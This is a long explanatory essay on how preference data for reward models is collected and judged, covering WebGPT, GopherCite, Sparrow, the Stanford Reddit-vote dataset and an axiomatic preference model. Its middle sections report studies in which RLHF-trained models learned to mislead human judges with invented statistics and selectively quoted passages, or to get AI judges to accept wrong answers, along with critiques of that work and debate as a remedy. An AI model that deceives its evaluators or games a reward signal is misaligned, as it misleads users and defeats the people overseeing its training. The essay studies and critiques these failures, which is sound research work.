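The team ran no experiment to separate these explanations. The third matters most for anyone collecting comparisons, because it concerns the dataset itself. The obvious fix is to collect new comparisons on the changed model's answers, as in Llama 2, but this would have been slow because each comparison took ten minutes.

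Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n barely improved on best-of-n alone. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so there is less variety to choose from among 64 attempts. Both methods also exploit the same reward model's mistakes. Tuning the imitation-only baseline's training length and randomness closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and reinforcement learning.

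Writing explained slightly more of the variation in the reward model's scores than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. The team therefore had the model being trained write 15 extra answers from the same quotes after each browsing session, which roughly halved the number of sessions it needed. If the reward model had learned mainly to judge research, browsing would probably have explained more of the variation than writing.

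Best-of-n uses more compute when answering, since every question requires n browsing sessions. Nakano and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of compute and found that some best-of-n sampling was usually worthwhile, but not too much. The good combinations were 4 answers from the 760-million-parameter model, 16 from the 13-billion one and 64 from the 175-billion one. Reinforcement learning still helped somewhat when there was only enough compute for one answer per question.

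### What more labels would buy

Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Doubling its parameter count raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points, though this trend was noisier. At those rates, the model would need to be about 23 times larger to match the gain from doubling the comparisons. Going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, a 230-fold increase, would add about 3.1 points, less than the 3.6 points from four times as many comparisons.

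In 2021, money spent on labels improved WebGPT's reward model more reliably than a larger network did. But each doubling of the comparisons takes twice as much labelling as the one before. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 takes about 170 hours, while going from 16,000 to 32,000 takes about 2,700 hours for the same expected accuracy gain of 1.8 points. The gains must also shrink eventually, because disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be.

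Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation-only model's score by about 0.13, enough to win 53% of pairs against the model trained on half as many. Doubling the team's 6,209 demonstrations would have taken about 1,550 hours. Best-of-64 raised the score by 0.75 using comparisons that already existed, so a team with a reward model would do better to use it fully before collecting more demonstrations.

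### A second reward model to check the first

Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers favours good ones, but it also favours answers that the reward model overrates. With enough answers to choose from, one may score highest mostly because of the reward model's errors. This is called over-optimisation, and it can't be detected from the reward model's scores, because they keep rising as the number of answers grows.

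Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a second, validation reward model on separate comparisons. The first model chose an answer and the second scored it. If an answer won only because of a quirk in the first model, the second would probably not share the quirk and would score the answer lower. They also used the validation model for most of their scaling experiments, because human evaluations were expensive and noisy.

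Testing best-of-64 directly would take 64 answers for each measurement. The team found a cheaper way, which reuses one set of N answers for every value of n. Sort the answers by the first model's score, from lowest to highest. The answer in position i wins a random group of n when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which happens with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

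where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiply each answer's validation score by this probability, add up the results, and the total is the expected validation score for best-of-n.

Suppose four answers, ordered from the first model's lowest score to its highest, have validation scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The expected validation score is 0.53 for a single answer, 0.72 for best-of-2, 0.75 for best-of-3 and 0.70 for best-of-4. The drop at best-of-4 is over-optimisation, since the answer that the first model scores highest gets only the second-highest score from the second model. A drop on a single question could be chance, so the team averaged over many questions.

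The validation model predicted human preferences well for up to 64 answers. Nakano and colleagues expected it to overestimate them for far more answers, and they did not find it reliable for models trained by reinforcement learning. Both reward models also learned from the same group of labellers, so if those labellers tended to reward confident writing or impressive sources, both models would learn to do the same and the validation model would not reveal the problem.

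### Where the answers were false

To test truthfulness, the team used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that people with a common misconception tend to get wrong. People judged 75% of the best model's answers true, and 54% both true and informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged careful answers. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, and all three sizes of WebGPT beat every GPT-3 model on both measures.

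The team cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence, which accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty. Empty answers counted as true but uninformative, so the 75% is slightly too high and the 54% slightly too low.

A quarter of the answers were still false, and some of those cited sources. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true, and it quoted an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues suspected that this happened because the questions differed too much from those in ELI5. Reddit users mostly ask questions because they want to know the answer, so the comparisons gave the reward model few examples of questions designed to mislead. They suggested training on such questions.

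The researchers also thought that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labellers found subtle inventions hard to spot. Most of the errors the researchers noticed came from paraphrasing or combining sources badly. Inventions that are hard to spot are a problem for the training data as well as the evaluation, because a comparison can't teach a reward model to penalise an error the labeller missed.

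Judging whether an answer is supported, rather than whether it is true, also rewards a model for finding convincing references and leaving out opposing evidence. WebGPT tended to accept a question's assumptions, which was an early sign of this. OpenAI added that citations make an answer seem authoritative, which can hide basic errors from users too.

### How citations sway the people who judge

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later examined how citations relate to human choices, using about 12,000 votes from people who had put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. A language model then checked, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 in a Bradley-Terry model, and irrelevant ones 0.273. Either coefficient would raise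 an even chance of winning to about 57%, so voters seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of whether they were relevant. The study is correlational, however, and voters may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons.

Researchers judge answers in their own field more critically. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports that they clearly prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that more citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, while more varied sources slightly raised it. In a second set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level labellers, each standard deviation increase in citations that did not match the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by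 about 10 percentage points.

Hou and colleagues advise anyone collecting preferences to give labellers explicit rules for judging citations and tools that show the relevant passage. WebGPT's labellers had both in 2021, so they were probably less easily swayed than Search Arena's voters. However, the model chose the passages they read, and it could quote a source accurately but selectively.

### Whether models learn to persuade labellers when wrong

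Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used imitation, then reinforcement learning against a reward model, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One of their reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. People then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide whether an answer was right.

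After reinforcement learning with that reward model, the answers were hardly more accurate, but people accepted wrong ones 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. With a reward model built for the task, the rate rose similarly, from 41.0% to 65.1%. Participants said invented statistics had convinced them, and the trained model also picked out passages that favoured its wrong answer, which is very close to what Nakano and colleagues had feared. In a programming version, people accepted wrong programs 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6%. However, the reward there was for passing two simple tests, so that result is weak evidence about training on human comparisons.

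The story experiment has since come under serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model had little chance of answering correctly. The reward model was given no story at all, so it had no basis for judging whether an answer was correct.

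Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned step by step and giving both models the full text of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the harmful pattern, in which reward goes up while accuracy goes down, disappeared. The pattern also disappeared when they kept the newer set-up but removed the text, although accuracy then stayed near chance. So the missing text explains why the original model failed to improve, but it can't fully explain the harmful pattern.

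They did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the other versions. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since labellers often can't read everything relevant. That is true of much labelling, but the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. The large effects it reported are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training on comparisons.

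The corrected experiment shows how much depends on the reward model's input. WebGPT's reward model was between the two set-ups. It received the quotes, so it could learn to reward answers that matched them, but it had no way to penalise selective quotation without the rest of each page and the pages WebGPT had not used.

Other evidence points to a milder effect on wording. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of political questions, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) each became about 4% more common. Vague qualifiers rose by nearly 10%. These counts of misleading language don't measure how many people came away with a false belief.

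### Debate as a remedy

Nakano and colleagues hoped to use debate to solve the problem of selective evidence. In debate, models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim, so a labeller would see what a one-sided answer leaves out. This was only a proposal in 2021. Several groups tested versions of it in 2026, with mixed results.

Two of them used weaker AI models as judges, on tasks where a program could check the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a judge as its only source of reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge, its peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and its accuracy held up through much more training. A model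 rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic needed a strict word limit because the judge favoured length. In early trials without a limit, the criticisms kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. If that also holds for human labellers, the extra reading would be manageable.

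The results with people are less settled. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read an argument written by AI, and chose again. After a debate between two models, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement that still left more than four in ten final choices wrong. After a conversation with a single adviser, which argued for one side whether or not it was right, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. A WebGPT labeller's situation is closer to the single-adviser condition, because the labeller reads each answer's case for its own claims.

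Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, padding or faulty logic, or to make a stronger first impression. They rewrote the side accusing the guilty suspect as often as the side accusing the innocent one, and the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average. They kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

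## GopherCite: choosing labellers who agree with the researchers

WebGPT's researchers tracked how often their labellers agreed with them. A few months later, a team at DeepMind made agreement with the researchers a condition of doing the work. Their system, GopherCite, like WebGPT, supports its answers with quotes from the web. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

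Each GopherCite answer is a short claim followed by a passage copied word for word from a web page. When asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated, GopherCite answered western Asia and quoted a page on the history of goats. A program sends the question to Google unchanged and gives the model long stretches of the pages that come back, whereas WebGPT browses the web itself.

### Starting without human-written answers

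GopherCite began with no human demonstrations, whereas WebGPT began with thousands. Menick and colleagues took questions, but not answers, from Natural Questions, ELI5, TriviaQA and SQuAD (a reading-comprehension set with more than 100,000 questions). They had first tried using the answers in Natural Questions, which pairs many questions with a short answer and the Wikipedia paragraph that contains it. They used a template to turn these answers and paragraphs into claims and quotes, but models trained on the result were poor and their answers lacked variety.

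So the team used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in front of a new question and letting the model continue the pattern. For Natural Questions, they drew the examples from five they had written by hand. For ELI5 questions, which need longer answers, Gopher wrote only the claim, and a program then searched the page for the passages most similar to it.

Gopher was bad at copying long quotes exactly, so when the model was quoting, the team allowed only tokens that continued a passage on the page. This guaranteed that quotes were genuine, so labellers only had to judge whether a quote supported the claim.

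Prompting produced tens of thousands of candidate answers. Labellers judged them, and the team fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 that labellers had found good. After only 60 updates to the network, the model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time without the block. The approach didn't require anyone to write answers, but it depends on a model that already produces some good ones. Menick and colleagues note that the approach had only recently become practical.

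Labellers then compared answers from the current best models. The team fine-tuned Gopher on the answers that labellers had marked as good, trained a reward model on the preferences, used the reward model for reinforcement learning, and collected new comparisons on the improved models. They repeated this cycle four times with short-answer questions and then twice more with ELI5, adding to the same training set each time.

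### What the labellers saw

The labelling screen showed a question and two answers, each with its claim in a blue box and its quote in a grey one under the page's title. It left out the web address, and the team told labellers not to search for anything. For each answer, labellers could tick two boxes:

- **Plausible**: the claim would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- **Supported**: the quote is enough to convince the labeller that the whole answer is true, without any further information.

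Labellers then chose the answer they preferred. If only one answer had both ticks, they had to choose it. Otherwise they could decide for themselves, though the team suggested favouring answers that are helpful, use natural English and "make you read less". The last suggestion is unusual because it works against the common tendency towards longer answers.

The team urged labellers to find some reason to prefer one answer. Labellers who couldn't could mark a tie, either between two good answers that were nearly identical or between two bad ones. They could also choose "genuinely unsure", for example when the question made no sense. WebGPT used a single option, "Equally good", for both good and bad ties. GopherCite gave both kinds of tie the same 50/50 label in training, but the ticked boxes still recorded which kind the labeller had chosen.

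Finally, labellers had to justify their choice in at least seven words and say which parts of the question and answers had mattered. This makes it slower to click through without thinking, and the comments later helped the team understand the labellers' reasoning.

### Twenty comparisons to get in

Candidates came from a crowdsourcing platform and had to live in the UK, speak English as their first language and hold at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 of them judged the same 20 Natural Questions comparisons, which the researchers had already judged. To pass, a candidate had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of three judgements: plausible, supported and preferred. InstructGPT had used a soft cut-off of 75%. Twenty-four of the 100 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who provided all the human labels in the training data.

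The researchers still checked members of the pool each time they joined a new task. Each labeller answered four easy examples written by the researchers, then saw the right choices with an explanation. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85% of participants passed.

How good is a test of 20 comparisons? Passing at 85% means getting at least 17 right. If a labeller's true agreement rate with the researchers is p, the chance of exactly k matches is

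C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k).

For p = 0.75, the chances of 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches are 13.4%, 6.7%, 2.1% and 0.3%, which add up to about 23%. Nearly one in four labellers at InstructGPT's standard would therefore meet the higher threshold by luck in any one assessment.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing on one judgement | Chance of passing on all three, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
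| 65% | 4% | almost none |
| 75% | 23% | 1% |
| 85% | 65% | 27% |
| 90% | 87% | 65% |
| 95% | 98% | 95% |

Requiring all three judgements makes the test much stricter, but they aren't independent, because a labeller who wrongly accepts a quote as support will often prefer that answer too. The real chances lie somewhere between the last two columns, and it's hard to say where. If all 100 candidates had a true agreement rate of 75% and their three results were perfectly correlated, about 23 would have passed, close to the actual rate of 24%. That is an extreme case, and the labellers who passed were very probably better than those who didn't, but the pass rate alone can't show by how much.

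The test also rejects good labellers. Someone whose true agreement rate is exactly 85% fails at least 35% of the time. Both kinds of mistake become rarer with more comparisons. On a set of 100, like the one WebGPT's labellers completed, a 75% labeller would reach 85 matches only about 1% of the time. Giving a second set of 20 to those who pass the first would take fewer comparisons, and a 75% labeller would pass both only about 5% of the time on a single judgement.

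Later work supports the basic design. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proves that when an employer sees only whether a labeller matched an expert on each item, a simple cut-off on the labeller's average agreement is the most powerful test available. It also stresses that differences in taste make the problem inherently hard, because a careful labeller who likes different answers can look just like a careless one.

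Even a two-question test gives some information about a labeller's accuracy. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people each judged nine comparisons, two of which were test questions with known answers. Those who got both right were also more accurate on average on the other seven.

### Whose judgement the labels carry

The screen makes labels more consistent. If two labellers each match the researchers on 90% of two-way choices and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match the researchers only 75% of the time, they will agree on 62.5%, and the reward model will train on much noisier labels.

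Choosing labellers who agree with the researchers makes the researchers' taste the standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this way of using labellers "extension", because the labellers extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Any disagreement then counts as the labeller's error. The paper contrasts this with treating labellers as a source of evidence, where they may know something that the designers don't. Removing people who disagree is reasonable under extension, but when labellers are a source of evidence, it discards the evidence they were meant to provide.

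By this argument, extension suits matters of style, where a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. It also makes clear who is responsible for the results. It suits factual questions less well, because designers usually have no special knowledge of them.

GopherCite's screen applied one 85% rule both to judgements of whether a quote supports a claim and to preferences between answers. Judging support mostly takes careful reading, so a candidate who kept disagreeing with the researchers was probably making mistakes. But a candidate could also have failed for preferring fuller quotes when both answers were well supported, which is a matter of taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, which here could have meant screening candidates on "supported" and "plausible" but not on their preferences.

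The researchers also used their own judgements to decide when to stop training the reward model, by checking its accuracy on ELI5 comparisons they had labelled.

### The training pairs and the extra loss

The final reward model learned from 33,242 pairs.

| Source of the questions | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 17,954 | 54% |
| FEVER | 5,817 | 17% |
| ELI5 | 5,338 | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 3,856 | 12% |
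| SQuAD | 277 | 1% |

A program, rather than labellers, created and ranked the pairs based on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which people had already marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. It turned each claim into a question such as "Is it true that ...?" and paired a "yes" with a "no", both with the same quote. The existing label determined which answer was preferred. In other pairs, the same answer appeared once with its real quote and once with random sentences. The researchers judged 50 of these pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time, which met the standard for admitting labellers. People compared the remaining 27,425 pairs.

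ELI5 supplied only 16% of the reward model's training pairs but four out of five of the questions used in reinforcement learning.

The reward model had 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of Gopher's size. Its input was the question, the claim and the quote, but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as the labellers. It was trained to predict which answer the labeller preferred, as is usual, and also whether each answer was both supported and plausible. The total loss was the average of the preference loss and this auxiliary loss.

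If the model scores A one point above B and the labeller prefers A, the preference loss is 0.31. Suppose the labeller also ticks both boxes for A but not for B, and the model predicted an 80% chance of two ticks for A and a 40% chance for B. The losses on those predictions are −log 0.8 = 0.22 and −log 0.6 = 0.51, which average 0.37. The total loss is then (0.31 + 0.37) / 2 = 0.34.

The second part is worth including because the preference loss depends only on score gaps between answers to the same question, so it can't distinguish the better of two bad answers from the better of two good ones. The ticks add this information because labellers gave them to each answer on its own merits. WebGPT's team had seen no significant gain from predicting extra annotations, but their labellers could usually skip those annotations, while GopherCite's boxes were part of every comparison.

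GopherCite needed scores that were comparable across questions, because it replied "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a fixed threshold.

### The results, and how far to trust them

Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 Natural Questions and 121 ELI5 questions. They measured how often labellers found an answer both supported and plausible.

| Answers | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
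|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation only, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |
| The corpus's own answer and paragraph | 83.5% | not available |

Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers added 30 points on Natural Questions and more than 20 on ELI5. As with WebGPT, choosing among answers helped more than reinforcement learning, although combining the two worked best on ELI5. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90% of its remaining answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible.

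Labellers preferred GopherCite's answers to those in Natural Questions 49.5% of the time and to top Reddit replies 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half. The Reddit figure is lower than WebGPT's 69%, but the comparison was harder because the team kept only questions whose top reply included a link, and those replies tend to be better than average. One labeller said that the two answers sometimes gave much the same information in different words.

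I would not lean on the exact numbers, a more personal reviewer might say, and there are several reasons for caution.

With so few questions, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points. The filtering favoured well-posed questions. Menick and colleagues picked the best value of n for each set using the same test questions, which biases the result upward. The people who judged the Natural Questions answers came from the pool that had labelled the training data, although new labellers judged the ELI5 answers.

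DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), describes the system as answering fact-seeking questions correctly, with satisfactory evidence, about 80% of the time. "Correctly" here means that labellers judged the answers supported and plausible, without looking anything up.

### Supported answers that were false

In the team's own test on TruthfulQA, many of GopherCite's answers were supported and plausible but not true. Labellers who saw the answers with their quotes judged 59.3% supported and plausible. Others compared the claims, without the quotes, to lists of correct and incorrect answers and judged only 22.4% true.

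Plain Gopher with a suitable prompt scored 31.0% for truthfulness. Part of that lead came from evasive answers, which count as truthful. The two systems were about level on answers that were both truthful and informative, at 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher, so learning to quote sources had brought no real gain in truthfulness.

GopherCite can give a false answer that matches the quote it cites. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

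The comments that labellers had to write suggest they could see that the answers weren't literally true. They ticked "supported" anyway, although the instructions mentioned truth. Such cases had not come up in the training data, so the quality checks never exposed the problem. An agreement test can only catch mistakes that people could make on its examples, and the first 20 examples here were ordinary Google searches.

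Better instructions would not solve everything, because a system that must always quote something is pushed towards the false answer when nobody has written a rebuttal. A true answer about Red Bull needs a page stating that the drink does not make people grow wings, and hardly anyone would bother to write one, while a quote supporting the false answer already exists. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because the myth that they use only 10% is famous enough for websites to debunk it.

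### Sparrow reuses the comparisons

DeepMind soon reused the data for Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web and show a quote with its reply (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The team trained Sparrow's preference reward model on 49,861 new comparisons and 23,412 from GopherCite, so nearly a third came from GopherCite. GopherCite's share of the pairs was closer to a sixth, because most of the new comparisons offered four replies and the team split each of those into several pairs.

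The old comparisons came from a different, larger model and used single questions instead of conversations, but they still showed which quotes support which claims. They could not show when a reply needs a quote, because both answers in every pair had one. Most of the new comparisons filled that gap by including both replies with evidence and replies without it. Glaese and colleagues also kept the auxiliary loss for supported and plausible answers, and reused GopherCite's ELI5 questions in reinforcement learning.

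Instead of using the 85% screen, Glaese and colleagues gave their labellers 5 to 10 practice tasks with explained answers, then required them to pass at least 75% of a set of comprehension checks. Excluding ties, labellers in one evaluation agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time, which Glaese and colleagues considered fairly low.

Sparrow's looser selection of labellers did no visible harm. On GopherCite's own ELI5 test questions, labellers found 54% of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible, against 59% for GopherCite, a gap well within the margin of error. They preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the screen, because Sparrow differed in many other ways and had learned partly from the screened labels. GopherCite's 59% is also eight points below the 67% it had scored earlier on the same questions, which is a reason for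 caution about the earlier figure.

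## Stanford Human Preferences: Reddit votes in place of paid comparisons

GopherCite's team paid only people whose judgement matched their own. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford used Reddit votes instead of paid comparisons. Their dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), released in early 2023, contains questions from 18 Reddit forums, including "Explain Like I'm Five", and the comments people posted in reply. The votes determine which of two comments counts as better.

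SHP has 385,563 preference pairs, about 18 times as many as WebGPT. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, labellers would have needed about 64,000 hours to produce them, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

### The vote-and-timestamp rule

A Reddit comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The Stanford team counts comment A as preferred to comment B only if A has the higher score and was posted later. An earlier comment has longer to collect votes, so its higher score may only mean that more people saw it.

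In one pair from the dataset, a cooking forum user wanted to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds and had been using tweezers. The documentation for *SHP-2*, the second version of the dataset, gives the times and scores of two replies from 13 November 2021. The third reply in this table is invented.

| Comment | Posted (UTC) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry stains fade within weeks | 16:48:30 | 166 |
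| Try Pectinex, an enzyme | 16:48:32 | 340 |
| Freeze the berries first (invented) | 19:48:32 | 90 |

The first two comments yield a label. The Pectinex comment appeared two seconds after the one about stains and still scored twice as high, so extra exposure can't explain its higher score.

Pectinex also outscored the freezing tip, by 340 to 90, but that pair is excluded because Pectinex had three more hours to collect votes. We can't tell from the scores whether readers preferred Pectinex or whether most of them left before the freezing tip appeared. The pair of stains and freezing is excluded for the same reason. If the freezing tip had scored 400, both of its pairs would have been included, with the freezing tip preferred.

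The list of conditions on the dataset's page reverses the timing rule, saying that A was written "no later than" B. The page's introduction gives the rule correctly, and the data field for how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared is consistent with it, since its value is never negative.

The rule discards a lot of data, some of it good. If timing had no effect on scores, it would discard about half of all pairs with unequal scores, and it must discard more than that because early comments tend to score higher. For example, if the remark about stains had won by 340 to 166, the rule would have excluded the pair because that remark was posted two seconds earlier.

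Some evidence suggests that the waste is worthwhile. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to short stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without the rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. Trained on 1.03 million pairs chosen with the rule, it reached 70% but strongly favoured the longer story. A set of only 43,827 pairs, chosen with the rule and balanced for length, did better than either. However, the test pairs had gone through the same selection, which gives models trained that way an advantage.

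### Forums, filters and the second version

The Stanford team chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions, value helpful replies and can base answers on something more objective than personal experience. The number of pairs from each forum varies widely. The engineering forum supplies 62,888, the two cooking and baking forums together supply a quarter of the dataset, and "Explain Like I'm Five" supplies 21,676, or less than 6%.

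Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a forum. The team started from those and searched for 25 similar posts to each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per forum. They then applied these filters:

- The post is a text from before 2023, with no edits and no adult-only label.
- The post has a score of at least 10, and each comment has a score of at least 2.
- Neither comment comes from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who asked.
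- No post contributes more than 50 comments.

Fifty comments on one post can form 1,225 pairs, so a few busy posts could still dominate the training data even after the timestamp rule removes most pairs. The team suggests limiting the number of pairs per post and training only on pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other. On the cooking forum, a model trained this way, with at most five pairs per post, was more accurate on test pairs with closer scores, despite having less training data.

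Stanford NLP released the second version, *SHP-2*, in July 2023. It has 4.8 million pairs from 70 Reddit forums and 59 sites on Stack Exchange, a moderated question-and-answer network. For Stack Exchange, the team also included answers with negative scores, because voters there usually mark an answer down for being wrong rather than abusive.

Some of these labels rest on very few votes. In an example from *SHP-2*, an academic asks what to tell an author who wants to know whether they reviewed the author's paper. One answer, which said it was fine to admit it, scored 2. Another, posted six hours later, told the story of a physicist who rejected one of Einstein's papers and never admitted it. That answer scored 5, so a difference of three votes made it the preferred one.

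The team asks users to cite *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), which is about measuring how hard a dataset is for a given model. The details of SHP come from the dataset's page.

### What a vote measures

Unlike a paid labeller, a Reddit user may read one comment, upvote it for any reason and never see the other. Each SHP label therefore compares two vote totals that may come from different people. The totals have an advantage over most of WebGPT's labels, which each came from a single person, because one careless voter can't produce a lead of 174 points.

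But voters don't judge independently, because Reddit shows the running score and a high score attracts more upvotes. The Stanford team warn that, because of this herding effect, models trained on SHP may not predict what people would choose if they voted without seeing the score. The timestamp rule doesn't remove the problem, because a late comment that gets a few quick upvotes can benefit in the same way.

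Voters also reward entertainment. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories, they found that the winners often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. These are merits in fiction, but in a cooking forum a preference for entertainment can push a joke above a useful reply. The remark about raspberry stains scored 166, though it didn't help with separating the seeds.

The votes also reflect who uses Reddit. Its users are disproportionately male and mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and each forum's regulars have their own tastes. A high score doesn't prove that an answer is very good, since evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit's top-voted replies 69% of the time.

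Votes can't show whether evidence supports an answer, which WebGPT and GopherCite paid people to check. Most Reddit comments cite nothing, and the Stanford team state that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. They name the AskHistorians forum as an exception because its moderators expect citations, but it supplies only 3,541 pairs, less than 1% of the dataset.

### From people's comments to a model's answers

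People wrote both comments in every SHP pair, but a reward model normally has to score answers written by a language model. These answers tend to be longer, tidier and more alike than Reddit comments, so a reward model could predict Reddit votes well and still be of little use for scoring them.

Reward models can learn to predict the votes. The Stanford team trained two, both named SteamSHP, on SHP and a set of paid comparisons from Anthropic. The larger, with 3 billion parameters, matched 72.8% of the test labels. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% depending on the forum, and the team warns that a model trained on one forum does poorly on an unrelated one. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) later reached 83.2% with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They also used SHP reward models for reinforcement learning, and in 63% of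 comparisons a larger PaLM 2 model judged the resulting answers better than a baseline's. This suggests that some of what a reward model learns from votes also applies to machine-written text, although the judge was a language model.

### Microsoft's axiomatic preference model

Votes did much worse in a test against paid human labels. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, without a timestamp rule. They then added pairs built so that one answer should be better for a known reason, which they called an axiom.

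Their loss also used the size of the vote difference:

loss = max(0, λ − [r(better) − r(worse)]), where λ = log₁₀(votes for better / votes for worse).

For the raspberry scores, λ would be log₁₀(340 / 166), or 0.31. If the model scored Pectinex 0.2 above the remark about stains, the loss would be 0.11. Once the gap reached 0.31, the loss would be zero and training would stop widening the gap, whereas training with the Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening it slightly. Machine-written answers have no votes, so the team fixed λ at 0.25 for pairs that include them.

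Each row of this table adds one kind of pair to those in the rows above it. The last two columns show how often the resulting model agreed with paid labellers on 500 difficult research questions, and how often it matched the labels in WebGPT's comparisons, excluding ties.

| Pairs added | Better answer | Worse answer | Research questions | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | More votes | Fewer votes | 38.3% | 51.1% |
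| Relevance | Answers this question | Answers a related question | 34.2% | 55.7% |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT with search results | ChatGPT without them | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT with search results | The same answer with false claims put in | not reported | 55.4% |
| Relevant sources | ChatGPT with relevant passages | ChatGPT with irrelevant ones | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Thoroughness | The top two human answers, merged by ChatGPT | A human answer with fewer votes | 66.8% | 58.1% |

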